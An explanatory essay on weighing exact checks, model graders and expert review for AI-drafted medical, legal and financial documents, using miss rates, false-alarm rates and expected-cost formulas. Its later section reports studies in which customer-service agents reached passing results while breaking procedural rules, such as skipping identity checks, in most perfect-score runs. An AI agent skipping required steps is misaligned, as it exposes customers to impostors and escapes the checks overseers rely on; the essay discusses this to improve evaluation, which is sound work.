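# Choosing between exact checks, model graders and expert review when a missed failure is costly

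## Graders, missed failures and false alarms

Hospitals, law firms and banks use AI systems to draft documents that people rely on. Some drafts are wrong, so each organisation needs a way to decide which to accept. Whatever makes that decision is a *grader*. It can be code, a second AI model or a person, and these differ in price, speed and the errors they let through.

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy during an appointment. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note for the medical record, writes a fluent note that covers the symptoms, plan and prescription but leaves out the allergy. A grader then checks whether the note should go into the record. If the grader passes it, the next doctor who opens the record has no warning against prescribing penicillin.

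Commercial products make errors of this kind. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 test consultations (no real patients) through three scribes and had a panel of AI models vet the suspected errors in the resulting 565 notes. The largest cluster, 111 of 618 verified findings, involved allergy status and medication lists. In one consultation the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In a chest-pain consultation, by contrast, the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. In one of the simulated medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the patient had a prawn allergy and the scribe entered "nil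 known".

All of these are *failures*, meaning outputs that nobody should accept because of something in the text, something missing from it or something the system did.

### Code, models and people

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company behind the Claude models, divides graders into code-based, model-based and human.

A code-based grader, or *exact check*, applies a fixed rule or compares the output with a known answer. For the clinical note, it might test that the allergy field contains something, or compare the field with the patient's existing record if there is one. Anthropic describes these graders as fast, inexpensive, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but lacking in nuance and brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. In the guide's example, from a benchmark called CORE-Bench, the grader rejected "96.12" because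 the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher found this and several other faults, the faults were fixed, and the model was run in a less restrictive set-up. Exact checks can also be too lenient. One that tests only whether the allergy field is filled in would pass the note with "nil known" in place of the prawn allergy.

A *model grader* is an AI model prompted or trained to judge another system's output, usually against a written rubric. It could check the note against the transcript for discrepancies. Anthropic says model graders are flexible, scale well and can handle open-ended text. But they cost more than code, need calibration against human graders, and are non-deterministic, so the same note can pass on one run and fail on the next. A missing allergy may be especially hard for them to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence,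 Not Absence*, a companion to their census of scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at.

*Expert review* is judgement by someone qualified in the field, here a clinician. Anthropic describes human grading as "gold standard" quality and recommends using it to calibrate model graders. Its guide warns that experts are expensive, slow and hard to find at scale, and a later table adds reviewer fatigue and disagreement between raters. Experts also miss things, and omissions are hard for them to catch for much the same reason as for a model. A clinician can see a wrong statement and delete it, but to catch an omission, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out, the clinician has to notice that something is absent and then reconstruct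 it from memory.

In its guide, Anthropic recommends using deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary and human graders judiciously. That order runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and it suits the guide's readers, who are mostly teams building and testing agents. For them, a failure that slips past a development test often means another round of debugging. It is less obvious that a hospital should start with the cheapest graders, and Anthropic notes in the same guide that systematic studies in law, finance and healthcare need human experts.

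### Before release, at the gate and afterwards

The price of a miss also depends on when the grader acts.

Before release, a team runs the system on a set of test cases and uses the grader's verdicts to help decide whether that version goes live. No patient is put at risk, and the team can repeat the test after every change. But the test cases may not resemble real use. A report from the US standards agency NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about controlled test environments and adds that AI systems can behave differently on identical inputs.

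A fault missed at this stage does repeated harm, because one verdict covers a whole version of the product and the fault reaches every clinic that installs it. The scribe census seems to include such a fault. In 53 findings across 22 consultations, one product left the clinician's stated working diagnosis out of the note. The omission occurred in both of the product's note templates, and the cluster contained no findings from the other two products. Fox and colleagues interpret this as a property of the product's note format. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the related concern that AI errors may be more uniform from one encounter to the next, and less conspicuous, than clinicians' errors.

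A gate is a grader that checks each live output before anyone uses it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a running guide that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar compiled from their students' questions, calls such checks guardrails. They are typically simple code that must run in a few milliseconds, and teams tune them to raise very few false alarms, since each one blocks a good response. Husain and Shankar would almost never use a slow model grader as a gate. This advice seems to assume that a user is waiting at a screen. A clinical note can usually wait a few minutes, which leaves time for a model grader or the doctor who signs the note to check it. When a gate misses a failure, one bad output reaches one patient, and there may be no later check before it does harm. Husain and Shankar acknowledge that in medical advice, letting a bad output through may be worse than blocking a good one.

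An audit examines outputs already in use, generally a sample. In the two-month pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%), rating each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Harm may already have happened by the time of an audit, and if the audit misses a failure, reviewers also lose the chance to correct the record and to learn that the problem exists. Missed failures also make the measured failure rate too low, which matters if the findings feed back into pre-release tests, as Rao and colleagues recommend.

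In Ontario, weaknesses appeared at two of these points. The province chose its approved scribe vendors through a procurement that awarded 4% of its points for accuracy and 30% for a presence in Ontario, according to Reevely (2026) in *Ontario civil servants routinely use unapproved AI*. Clinical and technical staff from the provincial health agency and the ministry tested 20 vendors and found at least one problem with every product and incomplete notes or omissions in 30% of the products, according to the Canadian think tank C.D. Howe Institute (2026). The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing and that the errors surfaced in testing, before real-world use, as reported in CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). That defence relies on doctors to catch errors, but the auditor general had found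 that nothing required them to confirm they had checked a note, and recommended building a mandatory confirmation into the software. A confirmation would record that someone claims to have read the note, but it would not measure how many missing allergies the reader catches.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Measuring that means comparing a grader's verdicts with the truth, or with the best available stand-in for it. A grader either flags or passes an output, which is either a failure or acceptable, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of 10,000 notes fall under each when 100 are failures. The grader catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of acceptable outputs, the same rates as in an illustration in hamel.dev's guide.

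| | Failure | Acceptable output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 80 caught failures | 495 false alarms | 575 |
| Grader passes it | 20 misses | 9,405 correct passes | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three rates describe the whole table.

- The *base rate*, b, is the share of all outputs that are failures before any grading: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- The *miss rate*, m, is the share of failures that the grader passes: 20 in 100, or 20%. One minus the miss rate is the grader's sensitivity, also called recall.
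- The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader flags: 495 in 9,900, or 5%. One minus this is its specificity.

The miss rate is the share of failures that the grader passed. The 20 misses are only about 0.2% of everything it passed, so someone who wants to make the grader look good can quote that figure as its error rate.

The base rate depends on the AI system that writes the notes, while the other two rates depend on the grader. All three also depend on what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same candidate errors in 115 notes under two different instructions. The model found at least one failure in 27.8% of the notes when told to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute, and in 96.5% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before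 it can learn much from any of these rates.

With the rates in hand, one can work out how many flags are real. Caught failures make up b(1 − m) of all outputs and false alarms make up (1 − b)f, so the share of flags that are real failures is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}$$

For the grader in the table, the share of flagged notes that are true failures is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. A clinician would read about seven flagged notes to find one true failure. The share is low despite the 5% false-alarm rate because that rate applies to 9,900 good notes, while the 80% catch rate applies to only 100 bad ones.

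Catching more failures barely changes the share of flags that are real. Even if the grader missed nothing, only about 17% of its flags would be real at the same false-alarm rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share to about 45%. The share also rises when the scribe makes more errors. At a base rate of 10%, 64% of the original grader's flags would be real. A grader that looks precise on a test set full of planted errors can therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms on live notes, where failures are rarer.

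The share of outputs a grader flags also doesn't show how often the system fails. In the table, the grader flags 5.75% of notes when 1% are failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this bias in model graders' scores. In one of its examples, a grader accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. That grader would flag 10% of outputs even if the system never failed. Rearranging the terms above gives the base rate as (F − f) / (1 − m − f), where F is the share of outputs flagged. For the table, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1%. The correction requires estimates of m and f from outputs that people have labelled.

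### Why a 99% accurate grader can miss everything

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is close to useless when failures are rare, though it is the figure people quote most often. If 1,000 notes include ten failures, a grader that passes every note without reading it is 99% accurate but misses all ten failures.

The grader in the table has an overall error of bm + (1 − b)f, which comes to 5.15%, so its accuracy is just under 95%. This is lower than the accuracy of the grader that reads nothing, even though the grader in the table catches eight failures in ten. At a base rate of 1%, the miss rate has only one hundredth of the weight in the formula, so raising it from zero to 100% lowers accuracy by just one percentage point. Any claim that a grader "agrees with experts 95% of the time" has the same problem when the experts' verdicts are treated as the truth, because agreement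 is then calculated in the same way as accuracy.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a real instance from Meta. Two graders judged the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, for an accuracy of 85%. The second missed 36 and raised 69, for an accuracy of 90%. Someone choosing by accuracy would have taken the grader that let through nearly twice as many violations. (The first grader's flags were real 32% of the time, as the formula predicts from its rates.)

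Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy* instead, the average of sensitivity and specificity. By this measure the first grader leads, 0.81 to 0.75, and a grader that passes everything scores only 0.50. Weighting the two rates equally makes sense for their aim, which was to compare how often different AI models misbehave, but a hospital deciding whether to release a note doesn't have that reason. Reading a good note twice takes a clinician a few minutes, while missing an allergy can do far more harm, so the hospital has to keep the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separate until someone has decided how much weight to give each.

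## How the cost of a missed failure changes the choice

One way to set those weights is to assign a cost to each kind of mistake and choose the arrangement with the lowest expected cost per output. That total includes the expense of grading every output and handling each flag, and the loss someone bears when a failure gets through.

Failures get through on a share bm of outputs, the base rate times the miss rate. Let L be the *loss per miss*, the expected harm, in money or another unit, when one failure gets through. If grading costs g per output, handling a flag costs h and F is again the share of outputs flagged, the expected cost per output is

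$$C = g + bmL + hF$$

The loss from a missed failure (L) can be thousands of times larger than the cost of checking one output (h), but failures may be so rare that the extra checking still costs more than it saves.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation's AI system writes drafts, and 1% of them are failures. A model grader costs $0.05 per draft and has the rates from the earlier table, 20% for misses and 5% for false alarms. An expert costs $15 per draft, misses 35% of failures when reviewing without a flag, and raises no false alarms. Drafts that the model grader flags go to the expert, who judges them correctly because the flag points to the problem. The example assumes that the model grader and the expert miss failures independently, though in practice they may well overlook the same ones.

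If the model grader works alone, the expert reads only the drafts it flags, which are 5.75% of the total. Grading and expert review then cost $0.05 + 0.0575 × $15, or about $0.91 per draft, and 20 failures get through in every 10,000 drafts. If the model and the expert both check every draft, the cost rises to $15.05 per draft, and flags add nothing because the expert already reads everything. Both graders miss 20% × 35% = 7% of failures, so 7 get through in every 10,000 drafts.

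| Invented example | Grading and flags, per draft | Misses per 10,000 drafts | Total per draft at $1,000 per miss | Total per draft at $20,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.00 | 100 | $10.00 | $200.00 |
| Model grader alone, expert settles flags | $0.91 | 20 | $2.91 | $40.91 |
| Both graders on every draft | $15.05 | 7 | $15.75 | $29.05 |
| Expert alone on every draft | $15.00 | 35 | $18.50 | $85.00 |

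The model grader alone is the cheaper choice at $1,000 per miss, and both graders together are cheaper at $20,000. The two plans cost the same when

$$0.9125 + 0.002L = 15.05 + 0.0007L$$

which gives L = $10,875. So reading every draft pays only above a loss of about $10,900 per miss. The expert's workload gives the same figure. The model grader passes 9,425 drafts in 10,000, and an expert who reads them all catches 13 of the 20 failures among them. That is one catch for every 725 drafts, at $15 a draft. At the other extreme, if a miss costs less than about $114, the organisation does better not to check at all.

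In this table, the expert alone costs more than the model grader and also misses more failures, though the second result depends on the generous assumption about flags. If the expert also missed 35% of the failures in flagged drafts, the model grader's plan would let through 48 failures in 10,000, against 35 for the expert alone. The $10,875 wouldn't change, because using both graders together would also let through 28 more failures, so the gap between that plan and the model grader's would still be 13.

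The break-even is much more sensitive to the base rate. It would be about $110,000 if 0.1% of drafts were failures, and about $1,000 if 10% were. If an organisation's AI system improves, reading every draft may therefore no longer be worth the cost, even though each missed failure does as much harm as before.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. For two graders of the same price, equal weights minimise expected cost only when L = h/b, which is $1,500 with these figures. At $20,000 per miss, a percentage point of miss rate costs the organisation about 13 times as much as a point of false-alarm rate.

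### Where the rule comes from

This kind of calculation long predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The system should reject when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, so the system answers only if the more likely class has a probability above 80%.

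Sending a draft to an expert is a rejection in this sense, and the $10,875 threshold comes from applying Chow's rule to all the drafts that the model grader passed, taken as a group. About 0.21% of those drafts are failures, so releasing one unread has an expected loss of 0.0021L. Having an expert read it costs $15 plus 35% of that expected loss, because the expert misses 35% of failures. Chow's rule also works for individual drafts if someone can estimate each one's probability of failure.

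*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general case. Each combination of a decision and what is actually true has its own cost, which need not be money. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, and it can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, the expert in the example reads every flagged draft although 86% of them are fine.

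Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which is an easy mistake to make. The cost table for a well-known German credit dataset assigned 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table counted the profit lost by refusing a good applicant but ignored the profit earned by lending to one. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted each failure a checking plan missed as a loss and each failure it caught as a gain. Measuring every plan against the same starting point, such as no check at all, avoids this.

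Leaving out L altogether is a bigger mistake. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) covers a cheap screener that forwards suspect work to a more expensive AI reviewer, and its formula for review costs is much like the one above. Screening saves money whenever the screener costs less than the reviews it avoids. The model grader in the invented example passes this test whatever a miss costs, because it costs five cents and avoids about $14 of review. *Jev-LiteMAS* adds that missed errors never reach the reviewer, so the detection rate has to be assessed together with the quality of the finished work.

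### Different failures, different losses

So far every failure has had the same price. In practice a misspelt street name and a missing allergy are both failures, and a grader may be much better at catching one than the other. Each class of failure k needs its own base rate, miss rate and loss, and the middle term of the formula becomes a sum:

$$\sum_k b_k m_k L_k$$

Suppose the 1% of failures in the invented example consists of critical omissions, which are rare and hard to detect, and other failures. The table shows the failures that the model grader alone would miss in 100,000 drafts.

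| Invented classes | Failures | Misses | Loss per miss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omissions | 100 | 65 | $50,000 | $3,250,000 |
| All other failures | 900 | 135 | $500 | $67,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | $3,317,500 |

The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the failures that get through are disproportionately the expensive ones, so the average miss costs about $16,600. If the expert misses 35% of each class, using both graders on every draft lowers the expected cost from $34.09 to $26.66. The average failure would cost $5,450 if it got through, which is below the break-even, so a choice based on that figure would wrongly favour the model grader alone.

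A better grader would be worth paying for mainly if it missed fewer critical omissions. Under the model grader's plan, halving the miss rate on those would save $16.25 per draft, compared with 34 cents for halving it on everything else.

Medical data give some support to the idea that severe failures are disproportionately omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice of 31 AI models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had sent questions to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm of doing or omitting them. Omissions made up 50.2% of the models' harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones. Some of that comes from the design of the test, since omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a program that recommended actions at random, but the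 models' share was still higher.

The worst model's advice had the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best model's in about 9%. If we use those base rates instead of 1% and keep the invented graders the same, reading everything is worth the expense when a miss costs more than roughly $400 for the worst model or $1,200 for the best, and almost any severe injury costs more than that.

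These rates come from 2025 models answering fairly puzzling outpatient questions, and they describe harm that could follow if someone acted on the advice. They may be too high for routine work or newer models. But an error counted as severe only if the raters all agreed, which lowers the rates. The value of the $15 review may also depend on which doctor does it. On 30 of the cases, ten internal medicine physicians working without AI scored 9.7 percentage points below the best model on Wu and colleagues' safety index. The physicians were writing advice, not checking it, so this gap doesn't measure how often they would miss an error.

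The safety index compares losses without assigning them a monetary value. It counts a mild error as 1, a moderate error as 5 and a severe error as 25. Wu and colleagues varied these weights and found that the top five models stayed fairly stable for weights near the ones they had chosen. This makes the weights reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't establish that a severe injury is as bad as 25 mild ones. A hospital that used the weights to measure losses would have to justify that ratio. It would also have to remove the cap of 25 per case, which prevents a second severe error in the same case from adding to the total.

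In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report error rates for 450 clinical notes from 18 experiments with GPT-4. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. Two doctors used a review platform called CREOLA to compare each note with the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. They found that 1.47% of the notes' sentences contained hallucinations, meaning statements the transcript did not support, and that 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences should have been reflected in the notes but were left out.

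Neither figure can go straight into the formula as a base rate, because a clinician accepts or rejects whole notes. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or 0.42 per note. The reviewers called an error major if it could alter diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were major, so Asgari and colleagues are right that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to lead to harm. But omissions were much more common, and the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A clinic with money for one extra check should probably spend it on omissions.

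Their experiments also suggest that changing the prompt can be a cheaper remedy than grading. Over four versions of one prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. That sample is too small to establish that the rate is close to zero, but halving the base rate of failures reduces expected loss as much as halving the miss rate, and changing a prompt costs far less than hiring reviewers.

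Asgari and colleagues rate risk on a grid adapted from medical-device safety, with five levels of likelihood and five of consequence. The worst consequence is death or permanent incapacity for several patients. Clinicians can fill in the grid without agreeing on a monetary value for any outcome. Its weakness for this purpose is that the lowest likelihood level covers everything under 1%, so a fatal error that occurs in one note in 200 gets the same rating as one that occurs in one note in 200,000, though the expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand.

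### What grading costs

Model graders cost far less than human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared GPT-4.1 with people who were not experts in the subject. Grading 47 school essays cost $0.19 with the model and $300 with an administrative assistant, who took about five hours at $60 an hour. Grading 48 answers to biology questions cost $0.16 with the model and $240 with a person. In both tasks, the person cost about 1,500 times as much as the model. At the rates of an online crowd-work platform, people would still have cost about 400 times as much.

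The model's scores were also closer to the experts' scores than the assistants' were, by 3 percentage points of the scale on essays and 1.5 on biology. Only the essay result was statistically significant. Three people graded each task, and Dev and colleagues calculate that their samples were too small to reliably detect differences of this size.

That result favours model graders, but it provides little evidence about whether they can replace a physician or a lawyer. The people in the comparison were not experts, and both they and the model graders were judged by how closely they matched experts' scores. The costs exclude the work of producing those expert scores, which an organisation starting from nothing would have to pay for. The comparison also doesn't measure how often a grader misses a failure, since a grader can be close to the experts' scores on average and still pass an answer that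 nobody should accept.

Other prices are in the same range. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong model grader and $0.000195 for a cheap one, with about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and a brief verdict. The invented price of five cents would buy 32 of the strong calls, so it would cover a long transcript. The doctors who annotated notes for Asgari and colleagues received £5 per note, but they were volunteers. A hospital that has to take a specialist away from patients will pay more.

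In the worked example, though, the price of the model grader hardly matters. Both main plans include it, so it cancels out of the $10,875. Even when the model grader is used alone, 86 of the 91 cents per draft go to the expert who reads flagged drafts. Switching to a grader at a tenth of the price would save 4.5 cents per draft, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 4% would save about 15 cents.

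### When the loss is uncertain

Base rates and miss rates can be measured, but the loss per miss is often a guess. A formula that includes this guess can give a precise but unreliable answer.

A rough estimate of L is sometimes enough, because the choice between the two plans depends only on whether L is above or below about $10,900. If everyone agrees that a miss costs between $50,000 and $1 million, they can have an expert read everything without narrowing the estimate further. A range of $2,000 to $50,000 includes the threshold, so the organisation has to find out more or decide some other way.

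Past incidents may be a poor guide to the average cost of a miss. Suppose 999 misses in 1,000 cost $500 each and the other costs $20 million. The average is about $20,500, high enough to justify using both the model grader and the expert on every draft. An organisation that releases 10,000 drafts a year after checking them with the model grader alone has 20 misses a year and an 82% chance of going ten years without a $20 million miss. The average loss in its records would then be $500, and its managers would reasonably conclude from those records that expert review was a waste of money.

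The organisation may also not bear the whole loss. Suppose a miss does $20,000 of harm, but the clinic pays only a fifth of it and the patient bears the rest. For the clinic, the model grader alone costs $8.91 per draft and both graders cost $17.85, so it chooses the model grader. When the patient's losses are included, that choice costs $11.86 more per draft than using both graders. Wu and colleagues avoided leaving out the patient's losses by telling their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and ignore costs to the health system.

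L should also include only harm that review can prevent. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when review budgets are limited, priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, what review costs and whether a reviewer can do anything about it. If the patient has already taken the drug by the time the expert opens the note, review can no longer prevent most of the loss, so that part should not count towards L.

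### A ceiling instead of a price

The main alternative is to set a limit on the number of missed failures the organisation will tolerate, then find the cheapest plan that stays within it. Statisticians call a version of this the Neyman–Pearson approach, which keeps one kind of error under a limit and minimises the other.

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, recommends limiting the rate of the worse error in disease screening because some consequences of error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to assign a precise cost. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners find a maximum error rate easier to interpret and choose than a set of costs, particularly with several classes of severity. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that weighting errors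 by cost does not explicitly control how often the worse error happens. A hospital that minimises expected cost might therefore end up with a miss rate that its patients would find unacceptable.

A ceiling has another advantage when other people bear the losses, because a regulator or professional body can set it. The clinic in the example above would then have to find the cheapest way to protect its patients adequately, whatever share of the harm it pays for.

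Whoever chooses a limit on misses also sets a price on preventing one, whether or not anyone works it out. Suppose the invented organisation allows at most 10 misses in 10,000 drafts. The model grader alone lets through 20. To meet the limit, the expert can read a random 77% of the drafts that the grader passed, which adds about $10.90 per draft across all 10,000. That is $10,875 for each miss avoided, the same figure as before. By choosing this limit, the organisation has in effect agreed to pay that much to prevent one failure, even if the people in it would refuse to put a price on a patient's injury.

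Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove a general form of this equivalence in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They compare Chow's model, which needs an explicit cost of rejection, with one that accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on accepted cases under a limit. Both lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts a case when its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it when the loss is above. (Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random, much like the random 77%.) The models differ only in how the threshold is set. Franc and colleagues see the limit as useful when the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection are measured in different physical units, such as injuries and hours.

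A limit on misses can also be in the wrong units. A 10% limit on the miss rate allows 10 misses in 10,000 drafts if 1% of the drafts are failures, but 100 if the AI system gets worse and 10% are. If the concern is how many people come to harm, the limit should apply to misses per draft released. A limit may also be impossible to meet with the current graders and AI system. The two invented graders together miss 7 failures in 10,000 drafts, so meeting a limit of 5 would mean finding a better grader, improving the AI system or not using it. Not using the system is the right choice for some uses, but a comparison of expected costs can lead to that choice only if it includes that option.

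Setting a limit on missed failures does not guarantee staying under it. Huang shows that a classifier tuned to catch 95% of cases in the data at hand catches fewer than 95% of new cases on average, because the tuning partly fits chance patterns in that data. The designer can fix this by correcting the threshold, or by setting a stricter target that makes the true rate very likely to meet the limit. Expected-cost rules have a similar weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

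For clinical, legal and financial work, it is probably better to use expected cost for common, modest failures and a ceiling on misses for rare failures that could kill or ruin someone. An organisation can learn from experience what a common miss costs, and it mostly pays that cost itself. For the rare failures, the average loss is the hardest number to estimate and the people at risk usually have no part in the calculation, so a ceiling is easier to defend. The organisation should still work out what it is paying for each miss avoided. If one department's ceiling implies spending $10,000 to avoid an injury and another's implies spending $1 million to avoid the same kind of injury, moving some of the experts' time from the second to the first would prevent more harm for the same money.

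## Exact checks and the failures they cannot see

Running an exact check on every draft costs practically nothing, but whether it is enough depends on which failures its rule covers.

Every exact check uses a rule to compare a value from the output with something else and return a pass or a flag. The simplest rule compares the value with a known answer. MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which AI models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, uses this kind of rule. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), a date has to match the reference exactly, while a number can differ from it by up to 5%. But a tolerance has to suit the quantity. If the right answer is a normal sodium level of 140 mmol/L, a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 133 to 147, and both of those limits are abnormal.

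Code can check a value against a limit without a reference answer. Suppose a hospital allows adults at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. The code reads the dose and frequency from a drafted prescription, multiplies them to get the daily total and compares it with the limit. It passes one gram every six hours and flags one gram every four hours, which comes to 6 g.

In law, the standard example of an exact check is looking up whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's CourtListener database and flags any it can't find. A good lookup also compares the case names, because a citation can have a real volume and page number that belong to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach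 and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348".

A financial check might reconcile a report with the ledger. If an AI-drafted report gives quarterly revenue as $4.2 million, the code adds up the ledger's revenue entries for that quarter and passes the figure if the total rounds to the same number. The figure would pass if the total were $4,187,350 but fail if it were $4,310,000.

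When an AI system takes actions, code can inspect the records afterwards. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the database for a reservation instead of relying on the message. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses simulated business tasks and compares the final database with the required one field by field. The agent can complete the task in any way, but the check rejects side effects such as a duplicate ticket or a refund on the wrong order.

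Code can also check the actions themselves by reading the agent's log. Anthropic's sample test for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A stricter rule would reject any refund that came before the identity check in the log.

Checks like these can cover far more material than people could. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which would take one person about 210 years at one reference a minute without breaks. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone.

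### All or nothing

Exact checks are reproducible, and the little randomness that remains comes from outside the rule, for example when a database fails to respond.

A correctly written check therefore catches every failure its rule covers and misses all the others, so each miss rate in the class-by-class formula for expected loss is either 0 or 1. If 30 of 100 faulty prescriptions exceed the daily limit and the other 70 name the wrong drug or ignore an allergy, the dose check misses those 70 however often it runs. A grader that missed each failure at random 70% of the time would miss only 34% after three independent runs.

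Testers can easily overlook this. A common way to test a check is to plant known errors in correct outputs. If every planted error is an overdose, the dose check will catch them all and appear to have a miss rate of zero.

### A correct result reached the wrong way

A check on the result can pass work that broke the rules along the way, a failure that *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, includes a task in which the agent files a dispute about a bank transaction. The outcome checker passes any dispute whose details match the customer's facts. It doesn't test whether the agent made the required disclosures or took the steps in the required order, so the benchmark grades the process separately.

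Rule violations can be common even in runs that pass an exact check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect score on a customer-service benchmark that grades the final database and the agent's final message. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule.

Not all of these violations matter much. In 11 instances the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator tool. In the example given, it added $248 and $259 correctly, and a bank could reasonably overlook the violation. Skipping an identity check is more serious, even if the customer turns out to be genuine, because another customer may be an impostor.

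Adding rules about the steps helps only where the steps leave evidence that code can check. A log may show that an agent sent a disclosure but not whether the wording was clear. For 30 of its cases, *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds a yes-or-no rubric about the agent's final response, because the database alone can't show whether the response met the requirements.

### A wrong answer key

A check against a reference answer is only as good as the reference. MedCalc-Bench used GPT-3.5 to match patients with suitable calculators, GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes, and Python scripts to compute the scores that serve as its reference answers.

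Ye and colleagues re-examined the 1,047 answers in the test set. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a tool for running code, recalculated each score without seeing the original answer. The researchers generally kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed, which left 887 cases. The original answer was off by more than 5% in 220 of these, and the score couldn't be calculated from the notes in another 66. These 286 cases make up 27% of the whole test set.

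The mistakes had several causes. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one value twice. Another question corrected for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores, with each score checked by one physician. They agreed with the new answer on 37 and with the original on 10. The original answers would be right much more often in a random sample, so this result doesn't give an error rate for the whole test. The 27% figure rests mainly on one AI model's recalculations. An earlier audit with different instructions found 26.6%, but it used the same model, so it adds less support than an independent audit would.

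Checking against a wrong key rejects correct answers and passes wrong answers that match the key. Four leading models from February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the corrected one. Wrong keys can also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%, while the copy trained on the corrected answers averaged 51.9%.

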